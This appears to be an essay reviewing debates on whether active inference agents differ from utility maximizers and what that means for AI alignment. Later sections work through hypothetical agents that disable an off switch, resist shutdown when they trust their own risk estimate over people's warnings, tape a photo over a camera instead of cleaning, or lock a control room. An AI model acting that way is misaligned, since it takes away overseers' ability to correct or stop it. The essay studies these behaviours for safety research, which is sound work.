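Byrnes accepts that the cortex predicts sensory input and learns from its errors. He objects to the free energy principle as a theory of the whole brain because it is an unfalsifiable tautology, as its proponents agree. A tautology can still be useful. Every proved theorem is a tautology in the same sense, and physicists constantly use Noether's theorem, which links each symmetry in the laws of physics to a conserved quantity. But Byrnes found every claim he had seen about how the brain works easier to explain without the principle.

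He proposed a test for any claim that the principle implies organisms behave in a certain way. The test is to try to think of something very simple that maintains its condition and its boundary but doesn't behave that way. If such a thing exists, the principle doesn't have that implication. A factory AI that repaired its own machines and turned everything around it into paperclips would, at least while its materials lasted, be a counterexample to Friston's claim that the principle disallows the paperclip maximizer.

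Byrnes also set a quiz about thermostats. Engineers treat a thermostat as a feedback system that turns on a heater when a room gets too cold. In the language of active inference, it predicts a constant temperature and makes the prediction come true. He asked what would happen if two thermostats controlled one heater. Suppose they are set to 20°C and 18°C. If the heater runs only when both thermostats switch on, the room stays at about 18°C, and if either is enough, it stays at about 20°C. This is easy to work out by thinking about switches, and much harder by thinking about two conflicting predictions.

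He also argues that the brain must use at least partly different methods for learning to predict and learning to act, even if one equation covers both. When a ball fails to bounce, a person finds out what they should have predicted, but when they make a bad move in chess, nothing tells them which move would have been better. In 2024 he added that people can want things they don't expect and expect things they don't want, as when a lottery player hopes to win but expects to lose. Active inference can represent this by separating prior preferences from ordinary forecasts, but then "expect" has two meanings.

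Leventov (2023), in *A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle*, answers Byrnes's 2023 post section by section. He mainly argues that generality is useful for alignment because nobody knows whether the first AI to match humans in all areas will be a reinforcement learner, a language model or a swarm of simpler systems. Researchers therefore need concepts that apply to all of them. "Reward" applies only to some designs, but researchers can ask about the goals of any design if a goal is a belief about the future. Leventov also thinks that control theory works best for systems that engineers designed part by part, and gives an incomplete picture of brains and neural networks, which grow through learning.

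Leventov cited an experiment in which neurons in a dish learned to play the video game Pong. The researchers connected human or rodent neurons to the game through electrodes, drew on active inference to design the setup, and observed apparent learning within five minutes. He thinks it would be hard to make sense of the result without the theory. The experiment is some evidence that active inference can suggest good experiments, but it isn't evidence about how an advanced AI would treat people.

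Leventov's most important concession is that the free energy principle is not a theory of agency. In his view, the principle covers a system's beliefs about the present. Active inference adds that the agent has beliefs about the future, which serve as its preferences, and that it chooses actions by expected free energy. He describes active inference as inspired by the principle, not derived from it. The added assumptions could be false of a given system, which answers the charge of tautology. Any prediction about AI also has to come from those assumptions, and someone has to show that the AI in question satisfies them.

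In the comments, Byrnes asked Leventov for an example of something that persists, so that the principle applies to it, but is not an active inference agent. Byrnes had expected a room with a thermostat and a heater to qualify, but Leventov had already counted it as an agent. If the category includes a heated room, we learn almost nothing about what an AI will do by placing it in that category. Leventov granted that knowing a system's actual algorithm gives a more precise account, but defended active inference as a more abstract description that provides common concepts for agents of different designs.

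Leventov calls active inference "doomed" as a general account of agency because it assumes that an agent can combine all its beliefs into one consistent set of probabilities, which he thinks most agents can't do. He compares it to Newtonian mechanics, which is wrong at a fundamental level but still very useful.

### Minds with conflicting parts

Kulveit (2018), in *Multi-agent predictive minds and AI alignment*, accepted much more of the objection. He gave his best guess at how human minds work, based on active inference, and warned that he had no formal training in neuroscience. In his model, a mind contains many subprograms that each track something, such as hunger or social status. Each one predicts a desirable state and signals an error when reality falls short.

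A person's behavior results from the parts of their mind interacting, and in general no utility function describes it well. The parts can get stuck in an outcome that none of them wants, like two players who keep defecting in the prisoner's dilemma. Kulveit thinks utility functions suit the individual parts better than the whole person. People also come closer to maximizing in narrow domains. For example, someone may trade stocks quite consistently but exchange money for free time at very different rates on different days.

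This did not reassure him. Many proposals for aligning AI have it learn what people want by observing or questioning them, which would be harder if his model is right. A person who strongly predicts failure and suffering may act in ways that bring them about, and an AI watching might conclude that the person wants to fail. An AI that asked questions could get different answers by appealing to different parts of someone's mind, which would give it a lot of room to manipulate them. Many of a person's preferences may also come from imagining what other people prefer, so an AI would struggle to learn them from one person.

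He also saw some grounds for hope. The parts of a mind should easily agree on basic matters, such as avoiding a horrible death. An AI might be safe if it were made of limited parts that dealt only with their neighbors and didn't care about the wider world.

A commenter replied that these problems don't depend on active inference, because beliefs are already hard to separate from desires within expected utility theory, as with the walker who leaves the umbrella at home. The commenter added that if a mind were a collection of agents with their own utility functions, that would be good news, because the AI would only need to divide benefits fairly among them. The commenter seems right about the source of the problem, but a fair division requires knowing which parts the mind has and what each wants. Kulveit worries that an AI could get that wrong or influence the answer.

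In 2025 Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, faulted expected utility theory for separating goals from beliefs, and active inference for ignoring conflict between goals. The formula for expected free energy partly supports the second criticism. If an agent's preferences about two matters are independent, their logarithms are added, and the agent picks the plan with the best total. Someone choosing between finishing a report and going to a friend's birthday party might do the same sum, but they might also promise themselves to leave the party early, resent the promise, and break it. Kulveit's competing subprograms could produce that sort of behavior, whereas a single score has no separate parts that could make or break a bargain.

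### Whether a safe agent needs stable goals

If an agent's goals can change as its parts bargain with one another, it may be less likely to pursue one thing to the exclusion of everything else, but it may also be harder to trust. Jeremy Gillen, also an alignment researcher, has objected that a safe agent needs stable goals. Suppose an AI revises itself 1,000 times, and each revision has a 0.1 percent chance of removing its concern for people. The chance that the concern survives every revision is about 37 percent (0.999 to the power of 1,000).

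A participant in the LessWrong discussion defended maximizers on similar grounds. To align a system that can examine and rewrite itself, we need to know that some of its properties will survive the process. The participant found expected utility maximization the least obviously unstable design, so it made sense to start there, even though nobody knows how to align a maximizer either. On this view, messier agents are harder to align because we can assume less about how they will behave later.

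Kulveit himself had asked what would happen to a mind made of parts if something put it under strong pressure to behave consistently. One possibility is that a single part takes control and "wipes out the opposition". An AI with many balanced goals could then become a maximizer while improving itself or through further training, in which case its original design would not protect anyone.

Leventov answered that active inference agents are stable by construction, because they want to go on being themselves. He said the ultimate limit of agency is perfect prediction, at which point an outside observer could no longer distinguish the agent from its environment. The other participant asked whether he meant all agents will eventually turn themselves into something like a rock.

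The nearer future matters more for safety, and the stability that Leventov describes is weaker there than it sounds. He allows that an agent may redefine itself, and says that it will then want to be what it has become. An agent could therefore switch from caring about people to caring about paperclips and be faithful to itself both before and after the change. This kind of stability doesn't answer Gillen's objection, which is about whether the concern for people would last.

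## Whether an active inference agent is a utility maximizer under another name

Leventov offered active inference as an alternative to utility maximization, while the participant remembered the two as equivalent. Both were partly right. Expected free energy includes an expected utility term, and an active inference agent with sharp enough preferences chooses the same plans as an expected utility maximizer. With vaguer preferences, it can choose plans that no expected utility maximizer would choose in the same situation.

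### Turning preferences into utilities

In the form with risk and ambiguity, the expected free energy of a plan is

G = KL[Q(o) || P(o)] + expected ambiguity

with Q(o) for the predicted observations and P(o) for the prior preferences. The divergence is an average difference between logarithms:

KL[Q(o) || P(o)] = E[log Q(o)] − E[log P(o)]

The average of log Q(o) is minus the entropy of the predicted observations, H[Q(o)]. Substituting this gives

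G = −E[log P(o)] − (H[Q(o)] − expected ambiguity)

The entropy measures how unsure the agent is about what it will observe. Subtracting the ambiguity leaves the part of that uncertainty that comes from not knowing the hidden state, and this equals the information gain.

Now let the utility of an outcome be the logarithm of its prior preference, u(o) = log P(o). The average log preference is then an expected utility, and

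G = −(expected utility) − (information gain)

An agent that minimizes G therefore maximizes the sum of expected utility and information gain.

The conversion also works in the other direction. Given a utility for each of a finite number of outcomes, we can define

P(o) = exp(β × u(o)) / Z

where β is any positive number and Z is the total that makes the probabilities add up to one. With β = 1, utilities of 2.20 and 0 become 9 and 1, which gives preferences of 0.9 and 0.1. Dividing by Z only moves the zero point of the utility scale, and β only changes its unit. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem leaves both free. But while a maximizer behaves the same way in any unit, an active inference agent doesn't, because β determines how much utility it will give up for a nat of information.

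Some active inference researchers use the vocabulary of utility themselves. *Active Inference with People* (2026) uses expected free energy to design experiments on people, and describes the preference term as the expected utility of a design. *Active Inference as a Model of Agency* (2024) makes the larger claim that active inference "englobes the principles of expected utility theory" and those of Bayesian experimental design, the theory of choosing the most informative experiments. According to *Active inference and artificial reasoning* (2025), behavior that minimizes expected free energy is optimal by the standards of both.

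Several alignment theorists have concluded that the two theories are equivalent, or nearly so. Ngo describes expected utility maximization as a special case of active inference that results from treating log preferences as utilities and ignoring the value of information. Gillen considers the two equivalent. Abram Demski has argued that at least one version of active inference reproduces expected utility planning perfectly, so choosing between them is mostly a matter of theoretical taste. He limited his claim because he had seen several ways of extending predictive theories of the brain to action and thought some of them had serious problems.

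Leventov denies that an active inference agent is a utility maximizer. He has written that we can't represent an agent that always minimizes free energy as maximizing some quantity over its lifetime, because the sum of its free energy over time isn't something we could sensibly call utility. But in the discussion of his reply to Byrnes, he said that a utility function can be recovered from active inference by taking the average log preference. The two statements are compatible if he means that utility is only one part of what the agent optimizes.

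However, Leventov's argument about lifetimes is weak. *Active inference and artificial reasoning* describes planning over longer periods as adding up the expected free energy of successive actions, so a total does exist. His better argument is that the goals of real agents are almost never sharp, so he would describe a goal by a probability distribution. An agent with such a goal may try to match the distribution, which can differ from maximizing.

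### An agent that prefers a gamble

Suppose there are two outcomes and the agent's observations reveal which one has occurred. Ambiguity is then zero, and G is just the divergence between what the agent predicts and what it prefers. Its prior preferences are 0.9 for outcome 1 and 0.1 for outcome 2. Plan A gives outcome 1 for certain. Plan B gives outcome 1 with probability 0.9 and outcome 2 otherwise.

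The utilities of the two outcomes are ln 0.9, or −0.105, and ln 0.1, or −2.303. Plan A has an expected utility of −0.105. Plan B has 0.9 × (−0.105) + 0.1 × (−2.303) = −0.325, so a maximizer with these utilities chooses A. The active inference agent chooses B, which has an expected free energy of 0 because its predicted outcomes have exactly the distribution that the agent prefers. The expected free energy of A is 0.105.

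The information gain accounts for the difference. The agent already knows what will happen under plan A, but seeing the result of plan B gives it 0.325 nats of information, which exactly offsets that plan's low expected utility. The agent gets credit for learning the result of a gamble it didn't have to take. This is stranger than the walker's curiosity about the window, because whether it is raining doesn't depend on whether the walker looks.

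If outcome 2 were a chemical spill, a lab robot with these preferences would rather follow a procedure that causes a spill one time in ten than one that never does. An engineer who entered 0.9 to mean "strongly prefers not to spill" would not expect this. Even an agent with a prior preference of 0.9999 for not being eaten would, in this fully observed setting, give its best score to a plan that gets it eaten one time in ten thousand.

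Sharper preferences change the choice. Cubing the odds of 9 to 1 makes them 729 to 1, so the preference for outcome 1 becomes 729/730. Now A scores 0.001 and B scores 0.335, and the agent chooses A, as a maximizer would. The agent switches to A at odds of about 26 to 1. But if the agent could also choose a plan that led to outcome 2 exactly once in 730 times, that plan would score 0 and beat A. At any finite odds, some possible plan would lead the agent to choose differently from a maximizer.

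### Why no utility function fits

The preference for plan B breaks independence, von Neumann and Morgenstern's condition that mixing two lotteries with a third in the same proportion shouldn't change which one the agent prefers. The agent prefers outcome 1 for certain, which scores 0.105, to outcome 2 for certain, which scores 2.303. Plan A gives a 0.9 chance of outcome 1 and fills the remaining 0.1 with outcome 1 as well, while plan B fills it with outcome 2. By independence the agent should therefore prefer A, but it prefers B.

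An expected utility maximizer gives each outcome a fixed value and weights it by its probability. Here the value of an outcome is log P(o) − log Q(o), which depends on how likely the plan makes that outcome. Outcome 1 is worth −0.105 under plan A and 0 under plan B. The agent scores whole probability distributions over outcomes, and no list of fixed utilities for the two outcomes can reproduce its choices.

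Scoring beliefs causes the same problem. Suppose there is a 50% chance of rain, and an agent indoors can find out whether it is raining by looking at a lamp. One lamp shows green for rain and red for dry weather, and another reverses the colors. The agent doesn't care about colors, and it would get 0.69 nats of information from either lamp, so it is indifferent between them. Now suppose someone picks the lamp by tossing a coin and the agent can't see the result. The agent can't learn anything about the weather from the color. Under the independence axiom, a mixture of two equally good lotteries is as good as either of them, but the agent considers this mixture worse by 0.69 nats.

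An expected utility maximizer would usually dislike the hidden coin too, because the maximizer might get wet if it can't see how the coin landed. But it values information only as a means to better outcomes, and its preferences among lotteries over those outcomes still satisfy independence. The active inference agent values the information even if it never goes outside.

We could keep the utility function by counting the plan as part of the outcome, so that "outcome 1 under plan A" and "outcome 1 under plan B" have different utilities. But this is close to Shah's construction, under which even a twitching robot is a utility maximizer, and it helps just as little in predicting what the agent will do.

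Preferring a mixture can be reasonable. Ngo points out that two people who both want a cake might agree to toss a coin for it, whereas an expected utility maximizer can't prefer the coin toss to both of its possible results. But people usually toss a coin for fairness, while an active inference agent that prefers plan B does so only because it is trying to match a target distribution.

### When the gamble adds no uncertainty

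Wentworth's *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* (2021) starts from utility and reaches the same mathematics. It shows that maximizing any expected utility is equivalent to minimizing the average length of a description of the world, in a code designed for some model of it. An efficient code gives common things short descriptions, as Morse code uses a single dot for the letter e. If the model makes it probable that a building site has a house on it, a finished house takes few bits to describe and a pile of lumber takes many, so building the house shortens the description.

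The average length has two parts:

description length = H[Q] + KL[Q || P]

where Q is the distribution of states that the agent's actions will produce and P is the model behind the code. For plan A the parts are 0 and 0.105, and for plan B they are 0.325 and 0. The totals, 0.105 and 0.325, are the expected utilities with the sign reversed. A maximizer thus tries both to make the world resemble its model and to make the world predictable. In a fully observed world, an active inference agent tries only to match its model. Critics who raised the dark-room problem accused active inference of a liking for predictability, but in this comparison it is the maximizer that has it.

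The two agents agree whenever their choices can't affect the entropy H[Q]. Wentworth noted that the entropy can be fixed for physical reasons, as in thermodynamics, and that we can also fix it by describing the situation differently. Suppose plan B rolls a ten-sided die and produces outcome 2 if the die shows a ten. Someone also rolls the die under plan A, where it has no effect, and the agent's observations include the result under both plans. The agent has no preference among the ten numbers.

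The active inference agent sees the die under both plans, so the die contributes ln 10 of entropy to each. Plan B's gamble adds no more, because anyone who has seen the die knows the outcome. The divergence is now 0.105 for A and 0.325 for B, so the agent chooses A, as the maximizer does.

The agent's preferences about the two outcomes haven't changed, and neither has the chance of a spill. Whether it matches or maximizes depends on whether its designers included the source of randomness in its model. It is odd for a robot's attitude to spills to depend on this, and it makes the robot hard to rely on either to match or to maximize. Wentworth suspected a connection with theories of the predictive brain and guessed that Friston "has already said all this".

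### When the preferences are sharp

The most thorough treatment of the question is *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* (2020), by the active inference researchers Da Costa, Sajid, Friston and colleagues. They asked when an active inference agent takes the actions that maximize reward. Their agent acts for a limited number of steps, and it knows the reward in each state and the probability that each action will lead to each state. They made its preferences proportional to exp(β × reward) and let β grow without limit, so that in the limit the agent preferred only the states with the highest reward.

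They proved that, in this limit, any sequence of actions that minimizes expected free energy also maximizes expected reward. In the example, β = 1 gives odds of 9 to 1, β = 3 gives 729 to 1, and the switch from B to A happens at about β = 1.5. The result still holds if the agent can't observe the state directly, provided that its inferences about the state are exact.

If several action sequences have the same expected reward, the agent chooses among them using the formula's remaining entropy term. When it can see the state, it picks the sequence that leaves its future states most varied, which Da Costa and colleagues describe as keeping its options open. A maximizer would have no preference among the tied sequences. This tie-breaker could affect whether such an agent lets people switch it off.

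An agent can sometimes get more reward by choosing each action after seeing the result of the last one than by following even the best fixed sequence of actions. Suppose pulling a lever opens either the left or the right door at random, and the agent gets a reward if it then walks through the open door. It can instead press a button that delivers the same reward with probability 0.6. The fixed plans "pull the lever, then go left" and "pull the lever, then go right" each succeed half the time. An agent that compares only fixed plans therefore presses the button, even though it would get the reward every time by pulling the lever and going through whichever door opens.

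The standard active inference scheme works with fixed plans, so Da Costa and colleagues could guarantee that it takes the best action only when it plans a single step ahead. A newer scheme called sophisticated inference works backward from the last step, working out what the agent would do in each state it might reach. In the limit of sharp preferences, this is the same as backward induction, so it maximizes reward over any finite number of steps. In *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*, Nuijten and van de Laar (2026) found that when actions had random results, agents that could adapt to what happened did better than agents with fixed plans.

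These conditions are demanding. Real agents have to learn how the world works, and the published version of sophisticated inference generally uses approximate inference to save computation. An agent's designers may also want it to choose at random among good plans, with probabilities proportional to exp(−G). At odds of 729 to 1, such an agent would still choose plan B about 42 percent of the time. But reaching the limit is not always necessary, because for any fixed list of plans with different expected rewards, some finite β is enough to make the agent's top choice the same as a maximizer's.

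Da Costa and colleagues' result makes it hard to claim that an active inference agent can't be a reward maximizer, since a designer can make it one by choosing its preferences. They do not argue that agents ought to maximize reward. They cite evidence that people also explore and keep their options open, and say that experimenters should test the rival theories against human behavior.

The reverse is also possible, because a method called control as inference can produce matching behavior from a reward function. The designer treats courses of events with higher reward as more probable for a successful agent, usually in proportion to exp(reward), and then infers which actions such an agent would have taken. Da Costa and colleagues relate this method to expected free energy without its ambiguity term, where the agent matches its predicted states to its preferred ones. Removing the agent's interest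 in information as well leaves expected utility. Leventov himself has said that, for the neurons that learned to play Pong, active inference can't be distinguished from a kind of reinforcement learning that rewards entropy. So if matching turned out to be a safety feature, designers could get it without active inference.

### A maximizer that pays for control

*Addressing the Subsumption Thesis* (Kuhn, 2025), a paper from the University of St. Gallen, approached the question from economics. The subsumption thesis is that expected utility theory is merely a special case of active inference. Active inference researchers had supported it with simulations of a T-shaped maze, where a reward is in one of two arms and a cue shows which. The agent has two moves. In one version, the right arm is worth 1, the wrong arm is worth −1, and the agent can't leave an arm once it has entered. The simulated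 active inference agent checked the cue, while the expected utility agent was reportedly indifferent to it.

Kuhn objected that a proper expected utility agent would care about the cue. Guessing has an expected payoff of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0, whereas checking the cue and then taking the reward has a certain payoff of 1. The agent would therefore check the cue even if it didn't value information for its own sake.

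In another version of the maze, the agent can correct a mistake. Over the two moves, it earns a total reward of 2 if it guesses right, 0 if it guesses wrong, and 1 if it checks the cue first. An agent whose utility equals its reward is indifferent, since guessing also averages 1. But economists usually assume that people dislike risk, which they represent by making each extra unit of reward add less utility than the one before. If utility is the square root of reward, guessing has an expected utility of 0.5 × √2, or about 0.71, and checking the cue has a utility of 1. Only an agent that is neutral about risk or enjoys it would not prefer to check the cue.

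In Kuhn's other counterexample, a paraglider chooses between two mountains separated by a chasm. She reaches the top of the lower one, at 1 kilometer, with probability 0.6, and the higher one, at 1.5 kilometers, with probability 0.4. If the reward is the height and β is 1, both choices have an expected reward of 0.6. Their outcomes also have the same entropy, 0.67, so an active inference agent is indifferent. A maximizer with square-root utility prefers the lower mountain, which has an expected utility of 0.60 compared with 0.49 for the higher, and a risk-seeking maximizer may prefer the higher.

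These examples refute the claim that a maximizer ignores information, but the paraglider example doesn't show a limit of active inference. An engineer could make the agent's log preferences proportional to the square root of the height, and it would then choose the lower mountain too. Kuhn recognized this possibility but thought that letting each agent have its own utility function fit poorly with the physical, non-subjective philosophy behind active inference. That may be true of the free energy principle, but in practice researchers who build active inference agents already give them preferences such as coffee over tea.

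The most useful part of the paper is a bridge between the theories. Kuhn considers a maximizer with limited capacity to deliberate, which must pay for moving the probabilities of outcomes away from their default values. It maximizes

E[U] − (1/β) × KL[Q || default]

where U is utility and Q is the distribution of outcomes that the agent brings about. Suppose the default is an even chance of each outcome, the utilities are 2.20 and 0, and β is 1. Guaranteeing outcome 1 gives 2.20 in utility at a cost of 0.69, for a total of 1.50. Settling for a probability of 0.9 gives 1.98 at a cost of 0.37, for a total of 1.61. That is the best this agent can do, so it stops at 0.9.

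Kuhn treats this best distribution as the agent's prior preferences. If the distribution doesn't depend on the action and the state can be observed directly, a limited maximizer and an active inference agent have the same objective. Plan B scores 0.105 better than plan A under both descriptions. An agent that seems to want to match a distribution can equally be described as wanting outcome 1 but facing a penalty for making sure of it.

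This interpretation matters for the argument about AI risk because control can become easier. A higher β lowers the penalty on control in the formula, and the agent then makes outcome 1 closer to certain. If a real agent's moderation came only from the difficulty of control, it would become more like a maximizer as it grew more capable. In an active inference program, however, the designer or the learning process sets β, which need not rise with the agent's abilities. Two agents could therefore pass the same tests and later behave differently.

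Kuhn found that the two objectives differ by the expected ambiguity when the agent can't see the state directly. For example, an agent might choose between watching a screen that shows one still picture and watching one that flickers at random between two. It likes both pictures equally and learns nothing from either. Expected free energy is 0.69 for both options, so the active inference agent is indifferent. The limited maximizer scores the still picture at 0.69 and the flickering at 0. Lower scores are better, so it watches the flicker.

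### Which expected free energy?

Researchers use several formulas for expected free energy, although the comparison so far has mostly treated it as a single formula. In *Reframing the expected free energy*, Champion, Bowman and colleagues (2026) compared four that the literature has often treated as interchangeable. They looked for one basic definition from which all four would follow, and found neither of the obvious candidates satisfactory.

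One candidate measures risk by comparing predicted observations with preferred observations, as in the derivation above. All four formulas can be recovered from it, though two of them only as upper limits on the score, and nobody has given it a rigorous justification. The other candidate compares predicted hidden states with preferred hidden states. It can be justified by assuming that the agent aims to reach the states it prefers, but only two of the formulas follow from it.

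Trying to use both kinds of preference in one agent can lead to contradictions. Champion and colleagues give an example that we can picture as an unreliable indicator light. In one state it is green 60 percent of the time, and in the other 40 percent. An engineer wants the agent to prefer seeing green 80 percent of the time. If p is the preferred probability of the first state, then

0.6p + 0.4(1 − p) = 0.8

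which gives p = 2, and −1 for the other state. These can't be probabilities. However the agent arranges the world, the light will never be green more than 60 percent of the time, so no preference over states corresponds to the one that the engineer wrote down.

The conflict disappears if each state always produces its own distinct observation. All four formulas then give the same score, so the choice between plans A and B doesn't depend on the formula. Friston and colleagues have derived expected free energy from the free energy principle under a similar condition, that random fluctuations are vanishingly small. Champion and colleagues point out that this derivation doesn't settle how the definitions are related when observations are uncertain, as they are for most agents outside a simulation.

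The name "expected free energy" is misleading. *Variational* free energy applies to observations that have already arrived. *Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles* (2025) states that the usual formula for expected free energy is not the average of variational free energy over future observations. Researchers generally adopt the formula because it splits neatly into preferences and information gain. That is a sensible reason for an engineer to choose an objective, but it weakens the claim that curiosity follows from the same principle as perception.

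Nuijten and van de Laar have tried to restore the connection between planning and minimizing variational free energy. They show that planning becomes a case of this minimization if the agent's model includes further prior beliefs that favor informative plans. But the agent then minimizes the expected free energy plus a complexity term, which is slightly different from the original formula. A later paper, *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?* (Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues, 2026), examines how this approach relates to other methods of planning by inference.

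Anyone who says that active inference is or isn't utility maximization therefore has to specify the formula. If preferences are over hidden states, the utility becomes log P(s), and the remaining terms are the entropy of the states minus the ambiguity, which does not in general equal the information gain. Da Costa and colleagues used this version. In the limit of sharp preferences, the agent still maximizes reward, but the reward depends on the state of the world rather than on the agent's observations.

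That difference affects behavior, as with the robot that could either clean a floor or tape a photograph of a clean floor over its camera. Its prior preferences might be 0.98 for a clean floor, 0.01 for a dirty floor that it can see, and 0.01 for a dirty floor behind a photograph. Its preference for seeing a clean floor, real or photographed, is then 0.99. If the robot is certain that both plans will work, comparing observations gives each plan a score of 0.01, and the robot is indifferent between them. Comparing states gives 0.02 for cleaning and 4.61 for the photograph, so the robot cleans, because that plan has the lower score.

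Champion and colleagues consider preferences over states mathematically safer because they are always valid. But when neural networks learn the hidden states, engineers may not be able to tell which state represents a clean floor. Preferences over observations are often more practical, but they score a photograph of a clean floor as highly as actually cleaning the floor.

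## Whether agents without a maximand still seek survival and power

A maximand is a quantity that an agent tries to make as large as possible, such as the number of paperclips. Agents with set points or vague preferences may lack one, but they could still resist being shut down and try to control their surroundings. If they do, replacing maximizers with such agents removes little of the danger.

Leventov expected as much in 2022, when he urged alignment researchers to study active inference. He argued that an agent, whatever its preferences, can keep lowering its expected free energy by learning to plan further ahead and to carry out its plans more reliably. He therefore equated minimizing expected free energy with instrumental convergence. He also worried that an AI given preferences that protect people might come to believe it was a free-energy-minimizing agent and put that belief ahead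 of those preferences. He thought a sufficiently intelligent AI could pick up the belief from the research literature, even if nobody had programmed it in.

Equating expected free energy minimization with instrumental convergence goes too far, because expected free energy is a rule for scoring plans, whereas instrumental convergence is a claim about which plans succeed for a wide range of goals. An agent with a strong prior preference for being off would use the same rule and look for its own off switch. The worry about the self-model also needs another step. On Friston's account even a rock minimizes free energy, so an agent can't learn what to do from believing that it minimizes free energy too. That belief becomes dangerous if the agent concludes that it has to go on existing and gives that conclusion more weight than people's safety.

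Leventov didn't know whether advanced AI would have to be an active inference agent. As a possible safeguard, he suggested an AI that could perceive the world only by talking to people. Such an AI would need people, but because its preferences would be about what they told it, it would also have a reason to influence what they said.

### An off switch

Suppose people will switch an agent off with probability 0.2 unless it disables the switch. It will end up either on or off. (An agent that is off observes nothing, but its model can still give that outcome a probability.) If its observations are otherwise exact, its expected free energy is the divergence between what it predicts and what it prefers. With a prior preference of 0.99 for being on, the scores are

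disable the switch: ln(1/0.99) = 0.010

leave it alone: 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.99) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.01) = 0.429

Lower is better, so the agent disables the switch.

If the preference for being on is only 0.8, leaving the switch alone scores 0 and disabling it scores 0.223. The agent picks the lower score, so it leaves the switch alone. A maximizer whose utilities were the logarithms of the same preferences would still disable it, because its expected utility would be −0.223 with the switch disabled and −0.500 with the switch working. The active inference agent starts to disable the switch too when its preference for being on reaches about 0.92. Its behavior depends on what it prefers and how sharply, both of which are set by the designer or the training rather than the theory.

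A preference for something other than survival can have the same effect. Imagine a cleaning robot that has no preference about whether it is on, but has a prior preference of 0.99 for a clean floor and predicts that the floor will be dirty if people switch the robot off. The two scores are the same as before, so the robot disables the switch to keep the floor clean, much as Omohundro's robot stays on to play chess.

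*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) contrasts this kind of self-preservation with survival as an end in itself, and describes an unexpected way that survival could become an end. Suppose people want an agent to shut down, and it gets credit for steps in that direction. If it mistakes the instrumental value of those steps for a reward in itself, it has an incentive to stay on so that it can keep taking them. Designers could also build survival in deliberately, as Christov-Moore and colleagues would.

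Even the tolerant agent, with its preference of 0.8, leaves the switch alone only while people probably won't use it. If the chance that they will switch it off rises from 0.2 to 0.5, the agent becomes indifferent between leaving the switch and disabling it. If they are certain to switch it off, leaving the switch alone scores 1.609, which is worse than the 0.223 for disabling it, so the agent disables it.

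### Wanting a chance of shutdown

Wanting a one-in-five chance of shutdown is very odd. If people removed the switch, this agent could improve its score by building a device that turned it off one time in five. Most engineers who wrote down 0.8 would probably have meant only that the agent should care about staying on, but not too much.

The oddity does exempt the agent from a well-known theorem of Thornley's, which the philosopher Thorstad (2026) sets out in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. The theorem is about agents that can press a shutdown button, leave it alone or prevent anyone from pressing it. Under six assumptions, an agent that prefers the outcome if nobody presses the button will reliably prevent anyone from pressing it, and an agent with the opposite preference will press it. One assumption is monotonicity, which means that an agent that prefers one outcome to another also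 prefers a higher chance of the better one. The agent with a preference of 0.8 violates monotonicity because it prefers being on for certain to being off for certain, yet likes a 0.8 chance of being on better than either.

The agent behaves still more strangely if the choice comes up every day. Suppose that on each day the switch works, there is a 0.2 chance that the agent is turned off permanently, and that the agent adds up its scores for the days ahead. Its best plan is to leave the switch alone today and disable it tomorrow. It will then have a 0.8 chance of being on today and the same chance on every later day, exactly as it prefers. But if it is still on tomorrow, it will know that, and the same reasoning will lead it to put off disabling the switch for another day. An agent that foresaw this would do better to set a timer now to disable the switch tomorrow.

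Thorstad describes how safety researchers Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained agents to randomize over their lifespans. The agents learned to collect coins in small grid worlds without tending to lengthen or shorten the game. The researchers measured this neutrality by the entropy of an agent's distribution over possible lifespans, which is highest when all lifespans are equally likely. An active inference agent with equal prior preferences for all lifespans would also score best with that distribution, because its divergence from those preferences is a constant minus the entropy.

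Thorstad objects that neutrality makes an agent give up too much reward. In one grid world, the game lasts two steps, or five if the agent presses a button, and the agent can collect a second coin only in the longer game. A neutral agent presses the button half the time, even if the longer game offers a thousand coins. The designers intend a neutral agent not to care how long it runs, so it has no reason to interfere with people's plans. But an active inference agent with equal preferences over lifespans wants an even chance of each, so it has a reason to interfere whenever those plans make the chances uneven.

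A more natural way to get an agent to accept shutdown is to give it a preference that shutting down can satisfy. Thorstad points out that a request to shut down is evidence that something is wrong, and compares an agent that responds to this evidence to his dog, which drops something it wants to eat when told to. Active inference can represent this quite easily. Suppose an agent's prior preferences are 0.98 for being on and doing no harm, 0.0199 for being off, and 0.0001 for being on and doing harm. It ordinarily puts the risk of harm from staying on at one in a thousand, so staying on scores 0.02 and shutting down scores 3.92, where lower is better. If an urgent request raises its estimate of the risk to 60 percent, staying on scores 4.86, so it shuts down.

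This works only if the agent believes the people who ask. If it trusts its own judgment more and raises its estimate to just 10 percent, staying on scores 0.61, so it resists shutdown. The agent must also have the preference against harm. Thorstad thinks Thornley's theorem doesn't show that an advanced AI would care so little about human preferences that it would ignore an emphatic warning of catastrophe, and that showing this would take a separate argument. That is fair, but it leaves open whether training will reliably make an AI care about those preferences.

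### Defending a set point

An agent with a target can be satisfied, which ought to limit what it wants. Bostrom's example of an agent that keeps rechecking its paperclip count shows how this limit can fail. In the version Salib and Goldstein (2025) retell in *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky*, the agent eventually converts the solar system into counting equipment. They find it hard to imagine a language model doing this, since such models learn mainly by imitating people and don't appear to be maximizers of any kind. But they warn that training models to optimize for correct answers could make them less human-like, and that even fairly human-like AI would compete with people for scarce resources, as people do with one another.

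Uncertainty about the future can carry a larger penalty for a set-point agent than uncertainty about a count. Suppose an agent keeps a room at 20°C, with a bell-shaped preference that has a standard deviation of half a degree, and a power failure that would leave the room at 5°C has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening this winter. By the formula for set points, the penalty for being 15 degrees too cold is 15² / (2 × 0.5²), or 450, so the average penalty from the risk is 0.45, nearly as much as for being half a degree off all winter. A backup generator that cuts the risk to one in ten thousand reduces the average penalty by 0.405. The agent's credit for learning the result of a gamble is less than 0.01 here, so the tendency to match a distribution hardly restrains it from reducing the risk.

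A second generator that cuts the risk by another factor of ten saves 0.04, and a third saves 0.004. If each generator takes 0.01 in effort, the agent stops after two. If advanced technology cuts that effort to a hundredth, the agent stops after four. This is somewhat reassuring because the agent's demands grow slowly as its abilities improve, at least while an easy precaution can always remove most of the remaining risk. But a generator doesn't help against a landlord who turns the heating down to save money. The agent treats the landlord as another disturbance, and its best precaution may be to lock the control room.

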